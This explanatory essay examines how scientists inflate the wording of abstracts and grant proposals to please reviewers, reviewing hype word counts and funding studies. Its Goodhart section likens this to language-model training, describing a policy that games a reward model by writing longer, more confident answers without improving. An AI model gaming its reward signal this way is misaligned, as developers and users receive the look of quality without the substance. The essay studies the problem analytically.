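# How scientists inflate wording, results and project choices to please reviewers, and what this suggests about AI trained on expert judgement

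## What reviewers see and what authors can adjust

Journals, conferences and funding agencies use peer review to choose which research to publish or fund. Researchers in the same field read a written account of the work, score it or comment on it, and advise an editor or agency, who decides. Hiring and promotion committees count the resulting publications and grants, so a scientist's career depends on getting through this process many times. Scientists notice what gets through, and they can change how they describe their work, how they present its results, which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods) they try to score well on, and which projects they take on.

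AI developers now create a similar pressure on purpose. They train language models to produce whatever a second model predicts people will rate highly, and some researchers train models to propose research ideas using expert scores as the target. Scientists have long tried to please expert judges, and their experience may show what to expect from these models. How much it shows depends on how the judging works. Here, an *evaluator* is anyone whose judgement decides publication or funding, such as a reviewer, an editor or a grant panel. *Merit* is the true quality of a piece of research, which an evaluator can only estimate.

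### How evaluators judge a paper

A journal editor first reads the submission and may reject it at once. Otherwise the editor sends it to two or more outside researchers, who write reports, usually without pay, and the authors often revise the paper at least once before the editor decides. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of reviewers, reported a median of four hours for a first review and two for a second look, though the work under review may have taken years. Respondents passed the survey on to colleagues, a method called snowball sampling, so its figures may not hold for reviewers in general.

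Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, where everyone submits by the same deadline. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.52%) in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS (2025) listed 21,921 technical reviewers, about one per paper, so each had to read several. ICLR (2026) reported 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, a little over four each. It accepted 27.4% of all 19,525 valid submissions, or 39% of the 13,763 whose authors kept them in until the decision. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, accepted 4,089 of 16,092 papers, about a quarter, according to Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

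NeurIPS (2026) gives its reviewers four criteria. Quality means the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims. Clarity covers the writing and organisation. Significance depends on whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them, and originality on whether the work brings new insight and differs clearly from earlier work.

Reviewers can partly check a paper's quality by reading it, though NeurIPS does not expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line of a proof. Significance is harder to check because judging it means predicting what other researchers will do, and at review time much of the evidence is the authors' own account of why their work matters. The criteria can also influence what authors choose to report. NeurIPS accepts papers about negative results, but it holds them to a high standard of significance and originality and requires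 the finding to contradict a popular belief. Authors who tried something plausible and found that it did not work therefore have a reason to look for another way to present the work.

### How a grant panel works

A grant application describes research that nobody has done yet, so reviewers depend even more on the text. The best-documented case of grant review is at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for funding medical research. Its reviewers score applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) tells them to judge the application as it stands, without trying to improve or redesign it.

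Since January 2025, under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers have given one score for importance, which covers significance and innovation, and one for rigor and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and their institution, and only record whether the expertise and resources are sufficient. NIH made this change to weaken the influence of reputation. Reviewers also give an overall impact score, their forecast of how likely the project is to have a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field.

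Very few panel members read any one application closely. According to the 2019 version of *First-Level Peer Review*, NIH's guide for applicants, a panel had about twenty members, and each application went to two assigned reviewers and at least one other reader. In the meetings described by Pier et al. (2016), the three assigned reviewers announce preliminary scores and summarize strengths and weaknesses, the chair opens the discussion to the panel, the three give final scores, and then everyone on the panel scores. According to the 2017 version of the NIH guide, the discussion generally lasts 10 to 15 minutes, during which the other members skim the application. The final score is the average over all voting reviewers, as Cobb (2026) explained in a newsletter for biologists. These accounts imply that most of the votes behind a score come from people who have skimmed the application and listened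 to three colleagues for 10 to 15 minutes.

Surveys by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) found that between 2012 and 2014 a reviewer spent 7.9 hours on each application, with 3.6 spent reading, 2.2 writing and 2.2 in the meeting.

The pressure at NIH has grown since. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* reports that more than 35,000 applications were awaiting the January 2027 council round, and most panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of the applications they receive, down from about half. The middle third can still be funded without discussion (NIH, 2025), but the lowest third cannot be funded. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that the success rate for research project grants fell from 21.3% in 2023 to 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025. Over the same period, applications rose from 51,883 to 62,592 and awards fell from 11,052 to 8,161.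 NIH thinks the fall in awards was partly because it paid out more grants up front.

Cobb reports that since November 2025, NIH has directed its institutes to weigh reviewers' scores alongside agency priorities and budgets. In August 2026, NIH asked for comments on a plan to report three broad categories instead of numerical scores.

### One study, two abstracts

Authors have a good deal of room within the same facts. Here is an invented study, first in a plain version.

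> Many adults with high blood pressure miss their tablets. Text-message reminders have helped patients with diabetes, and we tested them in 240 adults with high blood pressure over six months. Patients who received reminders took their tablets on 71% of days, against 68% in the comparison group (95% confidence interval for the difference: −2 to 8 percentage points). Among patients under 50, a subgroup we had not planned to analyse, the figures were 79% and 68%. Reminders may help younger patients, and a larger trial could test this.

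And the same study again:

> Missed medication is a daunting global challenge. We present a novel, scalable digital intervention for adults with high blood pressure. Patients under 50 who received it took their tablets on 79% of days, against 68% in the comparison group. These groundbreaking findings clearly demonstrate that text-message reminders improve adherence and could transform the care of millions.

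Every number in the second version is correct. "Daunting", "novel" and "groundbreaking" are *promotional language*, or hype, meaning subjective words that praise the work and that an editor could cut without losing information. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) applied a similar test to 550 sentences from the abstracts of funded NIH grants, 50 for each of eleven adjectives about novelty. It counted an adjective as hype if, for example, the word was itself an exaggeration or added nothing to the sentence.

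The annotators judged "groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" to be hype every time. "Novel" was hype in only 18 of the 49 sentences on which they could agree, because the claim of novelty often served a purpose. The distinction is not sharp, and the three annotators at first disagreed on 119 of the 550 sentences despite following the same written rules. Strong words are also sometimes accurate. Batalo and colleagues give penicillin as an example of a drug that really was revolutionary.

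The second abstract omits the main result, a difference that could easily be zero, and reports an unplanned subgroup instead, so deleting its adjectives would not fix it. This is *spin*, which means presenting a result so that it looks more favourable than the data support. The choice of verbs also adds to the spin. The plain version uses "may", a *hedge*, or word that weakens a claim, while the second uses "clearly demonstrate", a pair of *boosters*, or words that strengthen one.

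The study is *incremental work* in both versions, a small, predictable addition to what is known. Reminders had already worked in one disease, and the authors tried them in another. Much useful science is like this, but it is hard to present as significant or original, which makes the word "novel" tempting here.

A field has *framing inflation* if its typical abstract becomes more promotional over the years while the underlying studies get no better. A single author who writes a promotional abstract is only overselling. Promotional words have become more common in abstracts and grant applications, but it is harder to tell whether the merit of the work has stayed the same.

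### A score with a weight on presentation

A simple formula helps to keep the parts apart. Write the score that an evaluator gives as

S = M + wP + e

where M is merit, P is the strength of the presentation, w is the number of points that each point of presentation adds when merit is equal, and e is noise: the reviewer's mood, tastes and mistakes. The noise is not small, and reviewers of the same application often disagree.

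Suppose a conference has room for one of two papers. Paper A has merit 7 and a plain presentation worth 2. Paper B has merit 6 and a presentation worth 6. This example leaves out the noise for now.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6.6 | A |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | tie |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | B |

The decision flips from A to B at w = 0.25, the gap in merit (1) divided by the gap in presentation (4). The weaker paper can win even when evaluators care more about merit than presentation, if the papers are close in merit and far apart in presentation. Random error in the scores makes the switch gradual. If each score has random error with a standard deviation of one point, B beats A about 24% of the time when w is 0 and about 76% of the time when w is 0.5.

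Polishing a submission raises its chance of acceptance by a larger proportion when acceptance rates are low. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and an author of typical papers finds wording that lifts a score by a quarter of a standard deviation. If evaluators accept 25% of submissions, the author's chance of acceptance rises to about 34%. If they accept 13%, as NIH did in 2025, it rises to about 19%.

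If all but one author adopt the same wording, the cutoff rises by as much as their scores and their chances return to 25%, while the chance of the author who kept to plain prose falls to about 18%. Even honest authors who only want to keep their original chance therefore have to adopt the wording.

Evaluators can reasonably give presentation some weight (a positive w), because they cannot see all of a work's merit and presentation can be evidence of the part they cannot see. People who think clearly tend to write clearly, and the word "novel" is informative when an author uses it only for new things. NeurIPS also makes clarity a criterion in its own right. The weight is a fault only where it is larger than presentation's value as evidence justifies.

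### Goodhart's law, reward models and policies

A clue of this sort can become less reliable. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a university pays its staff by the number of papers they publish, that number will soon become a worse measure of how much they have discovered. In the formula, the law concerns the link between P and M. Evaluators start to reward a feature because good papers tend to have it. Authors then learn to add the feature without making their papers better, and the link weakens, although evaluators may keep rewarding the feature out of habit.

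AI developers face the same problem in a form they can measure. A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to predict the score an evaluator would give. Developers typically show people two outputs, such as two summaries of one article, and record which one each person prefers. After training on many thousands of these choices, the model can score outputs that no person has seen. Developers want this because human judgement is slow and expensive, while a reward model can score outputs continuously.

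The *policy* is the model that generates the outputs. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is an estimate, and if the people who supplied the judgements slightly favoured long or confident answers, it will favour them too. The policy then writes longer and more confident answers, whether or not they are better. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when training raises the reward model's score so far that true quality stops rising or starts to fall.

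### Four conditions

In this analogy, the author corresponds to the policy, the evaluator corresponds to the reward model, and w is the leaning. The claim under test is that human scientists are a precedent for generators that developers optimise against expert preferences. If they are, such training will tend to change machine-made papers and proposals in the ways that decades of peer review have changed human ones. The analogy alone doesn't establish this claim, which requires four things to be true of science.

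1. Evaluators reward some feature beyond what merit justifies. It is not enough that accepted papers contain more of the feature, since better papers might simply have more of it.
2. Authors move towards the feature. A change in the writing counts only if the reward plausibly drives it, and fashion or a shift in subject matter could produce the same trend.
3. Merit does not rise along with the feature. This is the hardest to check, because nobody has a reading of merit that owes nothing to evaluators. Citations, replications and comparisons with the underlying data are partial substitutes.
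4. The feature loses its value as a signal. A word, a framing or a top score that once helped evaluators to tell strong work from weak should help them less as more authors adopt it.

If the first two conditions hold and merit also rises, authors have learned to do better work or explain it better, and the evaluators got what they wanted. If the first three hold but the feature keeps its value as a signal, something must be stopping weak authors from copying strong ones, such as effort, expense or the risk of exposure. It would then matter a great deal whether a policy in training faces a similar obstacle.

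## The growth of promotional words in abstracts and grant applications

Several research groups have counted promotional words in scientific abstracts, and nearly all found a rise. The size of the rise depends on how it is calculated. In the same set of grant applications, promotional wording roughly doubled in 35 years by one calculation, and the average promotional word became about fifteen times as common by another.

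### How researchers count hype

Researchers usually choose a list of words that praise, then use a computer to track how often those words appear each year in a large collection of abstracts. Fraser and Martin (2009), in *Marketing data*, listed adjectives they had noticed becoming more frequent in journals. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, read random abstracts, searched a thesaurus and agreed on 25 positive words, including "amazing", "novel" and "robust".

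Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, looked for promotional adjectives in the abstracts of 901,717 grant applications that NIH had funded between 1985 and 2020, about 356 million words in all. They found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency had changed between 1985 and 2020 by more than chance would explain. A linguist and a biomedical researcher separately discarded the technical ones and read the rest in context. They counted a use as promotional if they could cut the adjective or replace it with a neutral one without losing information, and they kept every adjective that was promotional in more than 30% of its uses. This left 139 adjectives in eight groups, including importance ("critical", "key"), novelty ("innovative", "unprecedented") and problem ("dire", "unmet").

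The two readers mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The readers' kappa was 0.80 for which adjectives to discard and 0.82 for which of the rest were hype. Judging single sentences is harder. In the study by Batalo and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 before the annotators discussed their disagreements.

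Scientists write far more than they did in 1985, so raw counts of promotional words would rise even if nobody's style changed. Millar and colleagues therefore reported each word's uses per million words for each year. Vinkers and colleagues calculated the share of records with at least one listed word, which is simpler but grows when abstracts get longer.

Automatic detection tries to solve a problem with word lists, which cannot separate praise such as "an innovative leader" from a name such as "Creative Scientist, Inc." Batalo and colleagues told their annotators to label exaggerated and empty words as hype. Adjectives that expressed a positive judgement also counted if they came with an amplifier ("truly novel"), stood beside other words of praise, or appeared in a sentence that was promotional throughout. The researchers then trained several programs on the labelled sentences. The best,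 a version of the small language model BERT, classified 86.1% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 82.4% for a person who had not seen the rules. A program that always answered "hype" would have scored 73.1%. These percentages fit a test set of 108 sentences, which would mean the model beat the person by four sentences. The figures below all come from word lists.

### What the counts found

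Vinkers and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, for records from 1974 to 2014. The share with at least one of the 25 positive words in the title or abstract rose from an average of 2.0% in 1974–1980 to 17.5% in 2014. They reported this as a relative increase of 880%, but 17.5 is about 8.8 times 2.0, so the increase is nearer 780%. All 25 words became more common. The share with at least one of 25 negative words, such as "disappointing" and "inadequate", rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. In 20 journals with high impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), the share with positive words rose somewhat less, from 1.1% to 8.9%, which Vinkers and colleagues thought might reflect stricter editing and review.

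The share of abstracts in the NIH applications that contained at least one of the 139 promotional adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Over that period, 130 of the adjectives gained a combined 7,690 uses per million words, and the other nine lost a combined 686. Adjectives of all kinds made up about 104,000 of every million words in both years, so applicants were using different adjectives, not more of them. "Major" and "important" fell most, while "novel", "critical" and "key" gained most. Some of this change looks like applicants replacing mild words with stronger ones.

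Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, looked for the same 139 adjectives in 2,394,480 journal abstracts that reported NIH-funded research. Use of 133 adjectives rose by a combined 5,335 per million words, and use of the other six fell by 137. For 114 of the adjectives, the yearly trend in journals had a moderate or strong positive correlation with the trend in grant applications. Millar and colleagues suggested that researchers carry the wording of a successful application into their papers. They may be right, but any two series that rise for 35 years will correlate. They also cited related work which found that NIH applicants wrote more confidently over the period, using "possibly" and "perhaps" less and verbs like "demonstrate" and "establish" more.

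The trend extends well beyond medicine. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted words from the same list in the abstracts of almost 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024, adjusting for abstract length. Promotional words became more common in all 23 fields studied. Business abstracts had the highest rate for most of the period. The rise accelerated after 2022, as AI writing tools came into use, and computer science caught up with business. Promotional words were less common in mathematics than in most other fields.

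### Why 1,378% can mean a doubling

Millar and colleagues reported that the 130 rising adjectives in grant applications increased by 1,378% on average. This figure averages 130 separate percentages, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. Suppose a field has only two promotional words. One rises from 1,000 uses per million words to 1,900 (90%), and the other rises from 1 to 28 (2,700%). The average rise per word is 1,395%, but total use rises from 1,001 to 1,928 per million, so promotional wording in the field's abstracts has slightly less than doubled.

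Several words on the real list behaved like the second of these. "Sustainable" occurred once in the NIH abstracts of 1985 and rose by 25,157%. If one more applicant had used it that year, the increase would have been about 12,500%. "Actionable", "scalable", "transformative", "transdisciplinary" and "impactful" did not appear in 1985, so their increases are measured from the first year anyone used them, and range from 6,465% to 16,114%. These six words account for 43% of the average, which drops to about 830% without them.

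Words for importance and novelty gained the most. Importance words rose by 1,342 uses per million, or 50%, and novelty words by 1,790, or 207%. These figures imply 1985 levels of about 2,700 and 865 uses per million.

| Group of adjectives | Uses per million, 1985 | Uses per million, 2020 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2,684 | 4,026 | 50% |
| Novelty | 865 | 2,655 | 207% |
| Both together | 3,549 | 6,681 | 88% |

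The whole list had a net gain of 7,004 uses per million. These two groups alone stood at 3,549 in 1985, so the total cannot have more than tripled. It would have doubled if the other six groups together started at about 3,450, which is plausible because they include everyday words such as "effective", "strong" and "successful".

The 1,404% figure for journal abstracts is also easy to misread, because it is the average rise per word, not the rise in total use. Asian Scientist's *How Scientists Are ‘Hyping’ Their Research Proposals* (2024) described the increase of 5,335 uses per million as "an uptick of 1404 percent". If that were right, all 133 rising words together would have started at 380 uses per million, but "important", "critical" and "novel" alone started at about 430. A better estimate starts from the average for all 139 words over the whole period, about 6,040 uses per million. A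 steady rise around that average would go from roughly 3,400 to 8,600, or two and a half times the starting level. The true multiple is probably closer to three, because more of the abstracts come from later years, which pulls the average towards the later level.

The words with the largest percentage increases are still rare. In journal abstracts, "scalable" rose by 19,964% but gained only 22 uses per million words, while "important" rose by 139% and gained 414.

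### Longer abstracts

Positive words appear in a larger share of PubMed records partly because more records have abstracts and the abstracts are longer. In 2015 the linguistics blog Language Log counted the Vinkers words again in a bulk copy of the database. In that copy, 40.4% of the articles from 1975 had an abstract, compared with 85.8% of those from 2014. The share of records with a positive word rose tenfold, from 1.6% to 16.1%, while the frequency of the same 25 words rose about fourfold, from 292 to 1,152 per million words. The remaining factor of two and a half came from the larger amount of text.

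Vinkers and colleagues admitted that they did not correct for abstract length. They argued that longer abstracts would also have made their neutral and random words more common, and the neutral words had not become more common. But the neutral list contained words like "patient", "treatment" and "disease", which are probably so common in medical papers that their use had little room to rise.

A sentiment analysis of about 1.2 million abstracts in psychology, biology and physics controlled for length more directly by including it in the same statistical model as the year of publication. It used dictionaries of 15 to 35 positive words, after removing technical uses such as "care" in "intensive care unit". The average abstract grew from about 900 characters in 1980 to 1,500 in 2021, and length was the best predictor of whether an abstract contained a positive word. With length and field held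 constant, the odds of containing one still rose by 8 to 16% about every nine years, or roughly 40 to 90% over the four decades. Psychology abstracts were the most positive, and in all three fields positive words were more common towards the end of the abstract.

Promotional words became more common in orthopaedic abstracts mostly because the abstracts roughly doubled in length. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, searched 112,916 abstracts from 18 journals for the 139 NIH adjectives. The average number per abstract rose from 1.1 in 1985 to 2.6 in 2020, an increase of 136%. Per million words, however, the adjectives gained only 913 uses. Adding up the starting levels of the eight groups of adjectives gives a 1985 total of about 8,500 per million, so the increase was about 11%. The novelty group fell by 4%, mostly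 because "first" became less common.

Halvorson and colleagues also reported that use of "novel" rose by 10,500%. The word did not appear in the 1985 abstracts, so they assumed a starting level of one use per million, and it reached about 105 per million.

This objection has less force against the NIH studies and the study by Cunningham and colleagues, which measured promotional words as a share of all words from the start and found that the share rose.

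### Changes in the language and in the science

Changes in general English explain only a small part of the rise in positive words in scientific abstracts. Vinkers and colleagues found that the same words became 46% more common in Google's collection of digitised books between 1975 and 2009, far less than even the fourfold rise in Language Log's recount.

Word use in scientific abstracts can also change for reasons unrelated to self-promotion. Language Log found that "we" rose from 685 to 3,886 uses per million words in the same abstracts, a bigger rise than that of the positive words, probably because scientists switched from phrases like "the samples were heated" to "we heated the samples". A fourfold change in a set of words is therefore not remarkable in itself, and the argument that scientists are hyping their work has to rest on what the words mean.

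Promotional words may also have lost strength because people exaggerate with them so often, a process linguists call *semantic bleaching*. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36% of the funded NIH abstracts and "critical" in 25%, and Millar and colleagues thought the two words were coming to mean "new" and "important". If they are right, the 2020 abstracts make milder claims than a reader from 1985 would suppose, and the counts overstate how much the tone has changed. Evaluators would also learn less from seeing "novel" than they used to, as Goodhart's law predicts. The counts fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because they don't measure how evaluators read the words.

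The subject matter changed as well. *Has Psychology Become More Positive?* examined positive words in psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2017 as a possible effect of positive psychology, a movement that studies strengths and well-being. An abstract about hope or gratitude contains many positive words without praising the research. Likewise, a geneticist who calls a modern data set "massive" may be describing it accurately.

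### Word lists made with hindsight

Fraser and Martin chose words that seemed to be spreading, so they were very likely to find an increase. A fair test would also include promotional words that were popular at the start of the period and have since fallen out of use.

Millar and colleagues reduced this problem by using the data to choose candidate words, and by keeping words whose use fell as well as those whose use rose. But their readers judged whether an adjective was promotional from sentences written in 2020, so they could not have identified one that applicants used to boast in 1985 and nobody used by 2020. The method therefore leans towards finding growth, though it is hard to say by how much.

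Cunningham and colleagues later merged the Vinkers list with 55 terms from a separate study of academic hype and got much the same curves, though modern researchers chose those words too. The orthopaedic count is a harder test because it used the NIH list, which came from a different kind of writing. Of the list's 139 adjectives, 87 became more common, 40 became less common and 12 did not appear in either year. The NIH list is probably a better measure of NIH-funded researchers' habits than of hype in general.

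Counts of promotional words also include uses that aren't praise. In Language Log's examples from the Vinkers count, "bright" described honey, sunlight and a red glow, "supportive" mostly appeared with "care" or "treatment", and some authors used positive words to report failure, as with effects that "were not remarkable". "Significant" is on the NIH list because grant applicants mostly used it to mean "important", but in journal abstracts it usually refers to statistical significance.

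### When "novel" is accurate

"Novel" gained more than any other promotional word in both NIH studies. Batalo and colleagues judged 18 of 49 uses of "novel" to be hype, and 41 of 50 uses of "innovative". Between 1985 and 2020, "novel" gained 1,054 uses per million words in grant applications and "innovative" gained 391. If those shares held for all the added uses, about 390 of the added uses of "novel" per million words and 320 of "innovative" were promotional, or roughly half of the growth in the two words. In the other half, the word would have made a claim that the sentence needed.

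This is a rough calculation, because the sentences came from 2016 to 2020 and nobody has annotated a matching sample from the 1980s. If "novel" was hype in only one use in ten in the 1980s, real hype grew more than the word count suggests, and if it was hype in half of its uses, real hype grew less. Running a trained classifier over all the years would help settle this, if people first labelled some of the older sentences to check it.

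The annotators always judged some words, such as "groundbreaking", to be hype, but the guidelines had named these words as exaggerations in advance. One annotator looked for justified uses, and the group overruled them in discussion. The 100% figure therefore mostly reflects the guidelines and is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule is still sensible for grant applications, since nobody can know that a project is groundbreaking before it is done.

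### Samples of successful applications

Millar and colleagues studied only NIH applications that had won funding, so the trend they found has two possible explanations. Applicants may have started to write more promotionally, or reviewers may have come to favour the applicants who already did. In the second case, funded abstracts would become more promotional even if the whole pool of applications stayed the same. Millar and colleagues said they had no access to the unsuccessful applications and could not tell whether hype had influenced scores.

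Journal abstracts have a milder form of the same weakness. They too have passed through reviewers, but many papers that one journal rejects appear in another, so the published record is closer to everything that researchers write. The rise in Cunningham's 23 fields is therefore better evidence that authors changed their habits, but it doesn't show that they did so to please evaluators. Evidence of that motive requires comparing successful and unsuccessful applications, as Peng, Qiu and colleagues did in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024) with proposals to three large funders.

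### Wording and merit

A word count measures part of how authors present their work but doesn't directly measure its merit. Vinkers and colleagues acknowledged that science might have improved enough in forty years to justify the more positive words, but they thought it more likely that scientists exaggerate to get published.

Some of the words make increased promotion a more convincing explanation than better research. "Robust" and "rigorous" could become true of more studies if methods improved, and in some fields they probably have. But "unprecedented" and "unparalleled" compare a piece of work with everything else, so better methods across a whole field would not make them true of a larger share of its papers. Millar and colleagues found that "groundbreaking", "stellar" and "renowned" did not appear in the NIH abstracts of 1985 but later became popular, though some of the work funded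 in 1985 was presumably groundbreaking. These words are rare, however. "Novel", "critical" and "key" account for much more of the increase, and they could be true of both good and bad work.

The counts therefore support only half of the case for framing inflation. They show that promotional wording became roughly two to three times as dense in NIH-funded research and rose much less in orthopaedics, but they don't measure whether merit kept pace. Testing that would require comparing the wording of each paper or proposal with an independent estimate of its quality. Peng and colleagues came close to this when they found that proposals with more promotional language also had higher estimated innovativeness, so at least some applicants who praised their own work may have had reason to.

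## Whether reviewers reward promotional wording

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues compared funded and rejected proposals and found that proposals with more promotional words were funded more often. The words may have helped them get funded, or may simply have been more common in better proposals.

### Funded and rejected proposals

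The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, received 13,520 of the proposals between 2015 and 2022 and funded 16.8% of them. Researchers at a single American university sent the other 3,210, with 2,649 going to NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research across most of the sciences. Peng and colleagues searched the full text of every proposal for the 139 adjectives on the NIH hype list and divided the count by the total number of words. The typical proposal contained about one promotional word per 100, and applicants used them most in the first and last 500 words.

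They then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with one factor while others stay fixed. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.) They controlled for 13 variables covering the applicant's age, gender, earlier publications, citations and grant history, and features of the proposal such as length and readability. They also allowed for differences between years, programme areas and types of grant. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, and the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% to 21%.

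Peng and colleagues presented these two figures as the same change, but 46% higher odds only raises an 11% chance to about 15%. The near doubling requires a rise of two percentage points in the share of promotional words, the difference between a proposal with none and one with twice the usual number. The table below starts from their predicted chance for the median proposal, 14.8%, and applies the 46% figure to a proposal of average length (2,859 words).

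| Share of promotional words | Number in the proposal | Predicted chance of funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 11% |
| 0.6% | 17 | 13% |
| 1.0% | 29 | 15% |
| 1.4% | 40 | 17% |
| 2.0% | 57 | 20% |

Nearly every proposal contains words from the list, such as "important", "key", "first" or "detailed". The standard deviation of their share of the text was about 0.4 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of proposals should fall between 0.6% and 1.4%. Across that range, the predicted chance of funding rises from 13% to 17%. Four points would matter to an applicant, but the increase is far less than a doubling.

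The NIH and NSF proposals showed a similar but weaker pattern, with about 34% higher odds for each additional percentage point of promotional words. Few of these proposals had more than 2% promotional words, so the top of the curve is based on very little data. The association remained when the researchers excluded 26 proposals with extreme values.

*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked only at biomedical research, using 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 2,439 that Northwestern University staff sent to NIH. An extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 47% higher odds of funding at the foundation (95% confidence interval 25% to 71%) and 51% higher odds at NIH (10% to 111%). This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two papers share four authors and the foundation's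 applications come from the same years, so many of the proposals are probably the same.

The raw difference in promotional wording between funded and rejected applications was too small to identify the funded ones by counting such words. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in the foundation's funded applications and 0.98% in its rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a 2,800-word proposal. At NIH the figures were 0.93% and 0.89%, a difference of three to four words in 8,500.

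### Merit that the controls miss

In the formula S = M + wP + e, the regressions are meant to estimate w, the reward for presentation when merit is equal. They estimate it correctly only if the control variables capture merit. If each extra point of presentation tends to come with b points of merit that the controls miss, the regressions estimate w + b instead. If people with better ideas use more hype, b could account for most of the result. If hype earns a bonus unrelated to merit, b is close to zero and nearly all of the result is w.

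The controls give some evidence that the association between promotional words and funding doesn't just reflect strong applicants using more of them. An applicant's academic record and earlier grant success were the strongest predictors of funding, but when Qiu and colleagues added them to the regression, the association stayed the same or grew slightly. Age may be part of the reason. The youngest applicants used about 50% more promotional words than the oldest (1.2% of their text against 0.8%), and young researchers usually have shorter records.

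But merit includes more than an applicant's career, and none of the controls measured how good the idea was or how well the applicant had planned the study. Reviewers could see both, at least in part. An applicant who has spent three months on a proposal may have both a better design and more promotional wording, and the regression would attribute some of the design's effect on reviewers to the wording.

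The word list makes this worse because it includes "rigorous", "detailed", "systematic", "multidisciplinary", "experienced" and "qualified". Someone with a detailed plan and an experienced team will use those words because they are true, and reviewers are supposed to reward the plan and the team. The association held when the researchers randomly removed up to 20% of the listed words, but each removal left most of the descriptive words in place. A better check would separate words that are nearly always empty in a proposal, such as "stellar" and "incredible", from words that a reviewer can compare with the plan.

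The list also may not measure a single habit. Peng and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how far the items on a list rise and fall together, of 0.57 for the Novo Nordisk proposals, which they called acceptable. With 139 words on the list, that value implies an average correlation between any two words of only about 0.01, so an applicant who uses one word, such as "unprecedented", is on average barely more likely than anyone else to use another, such as "robust".

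### Hype as a signal of novelty

The researchers lean towards reading promotional wording as an honest signal of an idea's merit. Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), an article about the study, opens by claiming that promotional language matters for "actually conveying the merits of good ideas".

Their main evidence is a measure of innovativeness based on which journals a proposal cites together. A heart journal and a metallurgy journal, for example, would be a rarer pair than two heart journals. They compared how often each pair occurs in published work with how often it would occur by chance, and scored proposals higher when their most unusual pairs were rarer by this comparison. Among the 11,550 Novo Nordisk proposals with usable references, each extra percentage point of promotional words went with 1.4 more points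 of innovativeness (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.9).

This association is statistically reliable but very weak. The median score was 7.99, and the typical proposal scored about 6 points above or below it. A proposal with one standard deviation more hype than average would score about 0.6 points higher, a tenth of that distance. A reviewer who judged novelty by the density of promotional words would do little better than guessing.

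A more basic problem is that the innovativeness score did not predict funding. If reviewers favoured promotional proposals for their novelty, the more novel proposals should have done better. Perhaps reviewers liked claims of novelty more than novelty itself, which would fit other evidence that panels prefer conventional projects. Or perhaps pairs of journals are a poor measure of what reviewers mean by a new idea. In that case the score's failure to predict funding means little, but its correlation with hype is also weak evidence that the hype was honest.

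The papers that came out of funded proposals are better evidence for the view that promotional wording is an honest signal of quality. Proposals with more hype led to slightly more papers, and in more prestigious journals. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 for proposals with 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%.

Peng and colleagues used journal impact factors because many of the papers were too recent to have collected citations. But a paper gets into a prestigious journal by persuading editors and reviewers. If they also like promotional wording, and scientists write their papers the way they write their proposals, hype would predict impact factors even if it had no connection with merit.

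### The word-substitution experiment

The same study included a computer experiment. A graduate student who had worked in a university grant office chose about 13 neutral synonyms for each of the 139 promotional words. "Unique" could become "specific", and "revolutionary" could become "different". A program then replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of these words in each proposal with randomly chosen synonyms, and repeated this 100 times. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, scored the original and altered versions for positive sentiment, so the experiment did not test how reviewers respond.

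When the program replaced every promotional word, the score fell for about 88% of the NSF proposals and 92% of the NIH ones. When it replaced a quarter of the words, the score fell for just under 70% of the proposals to each agency. Peng and colleagues concluded that promotional words may give readers a more positive impression of a proposal.

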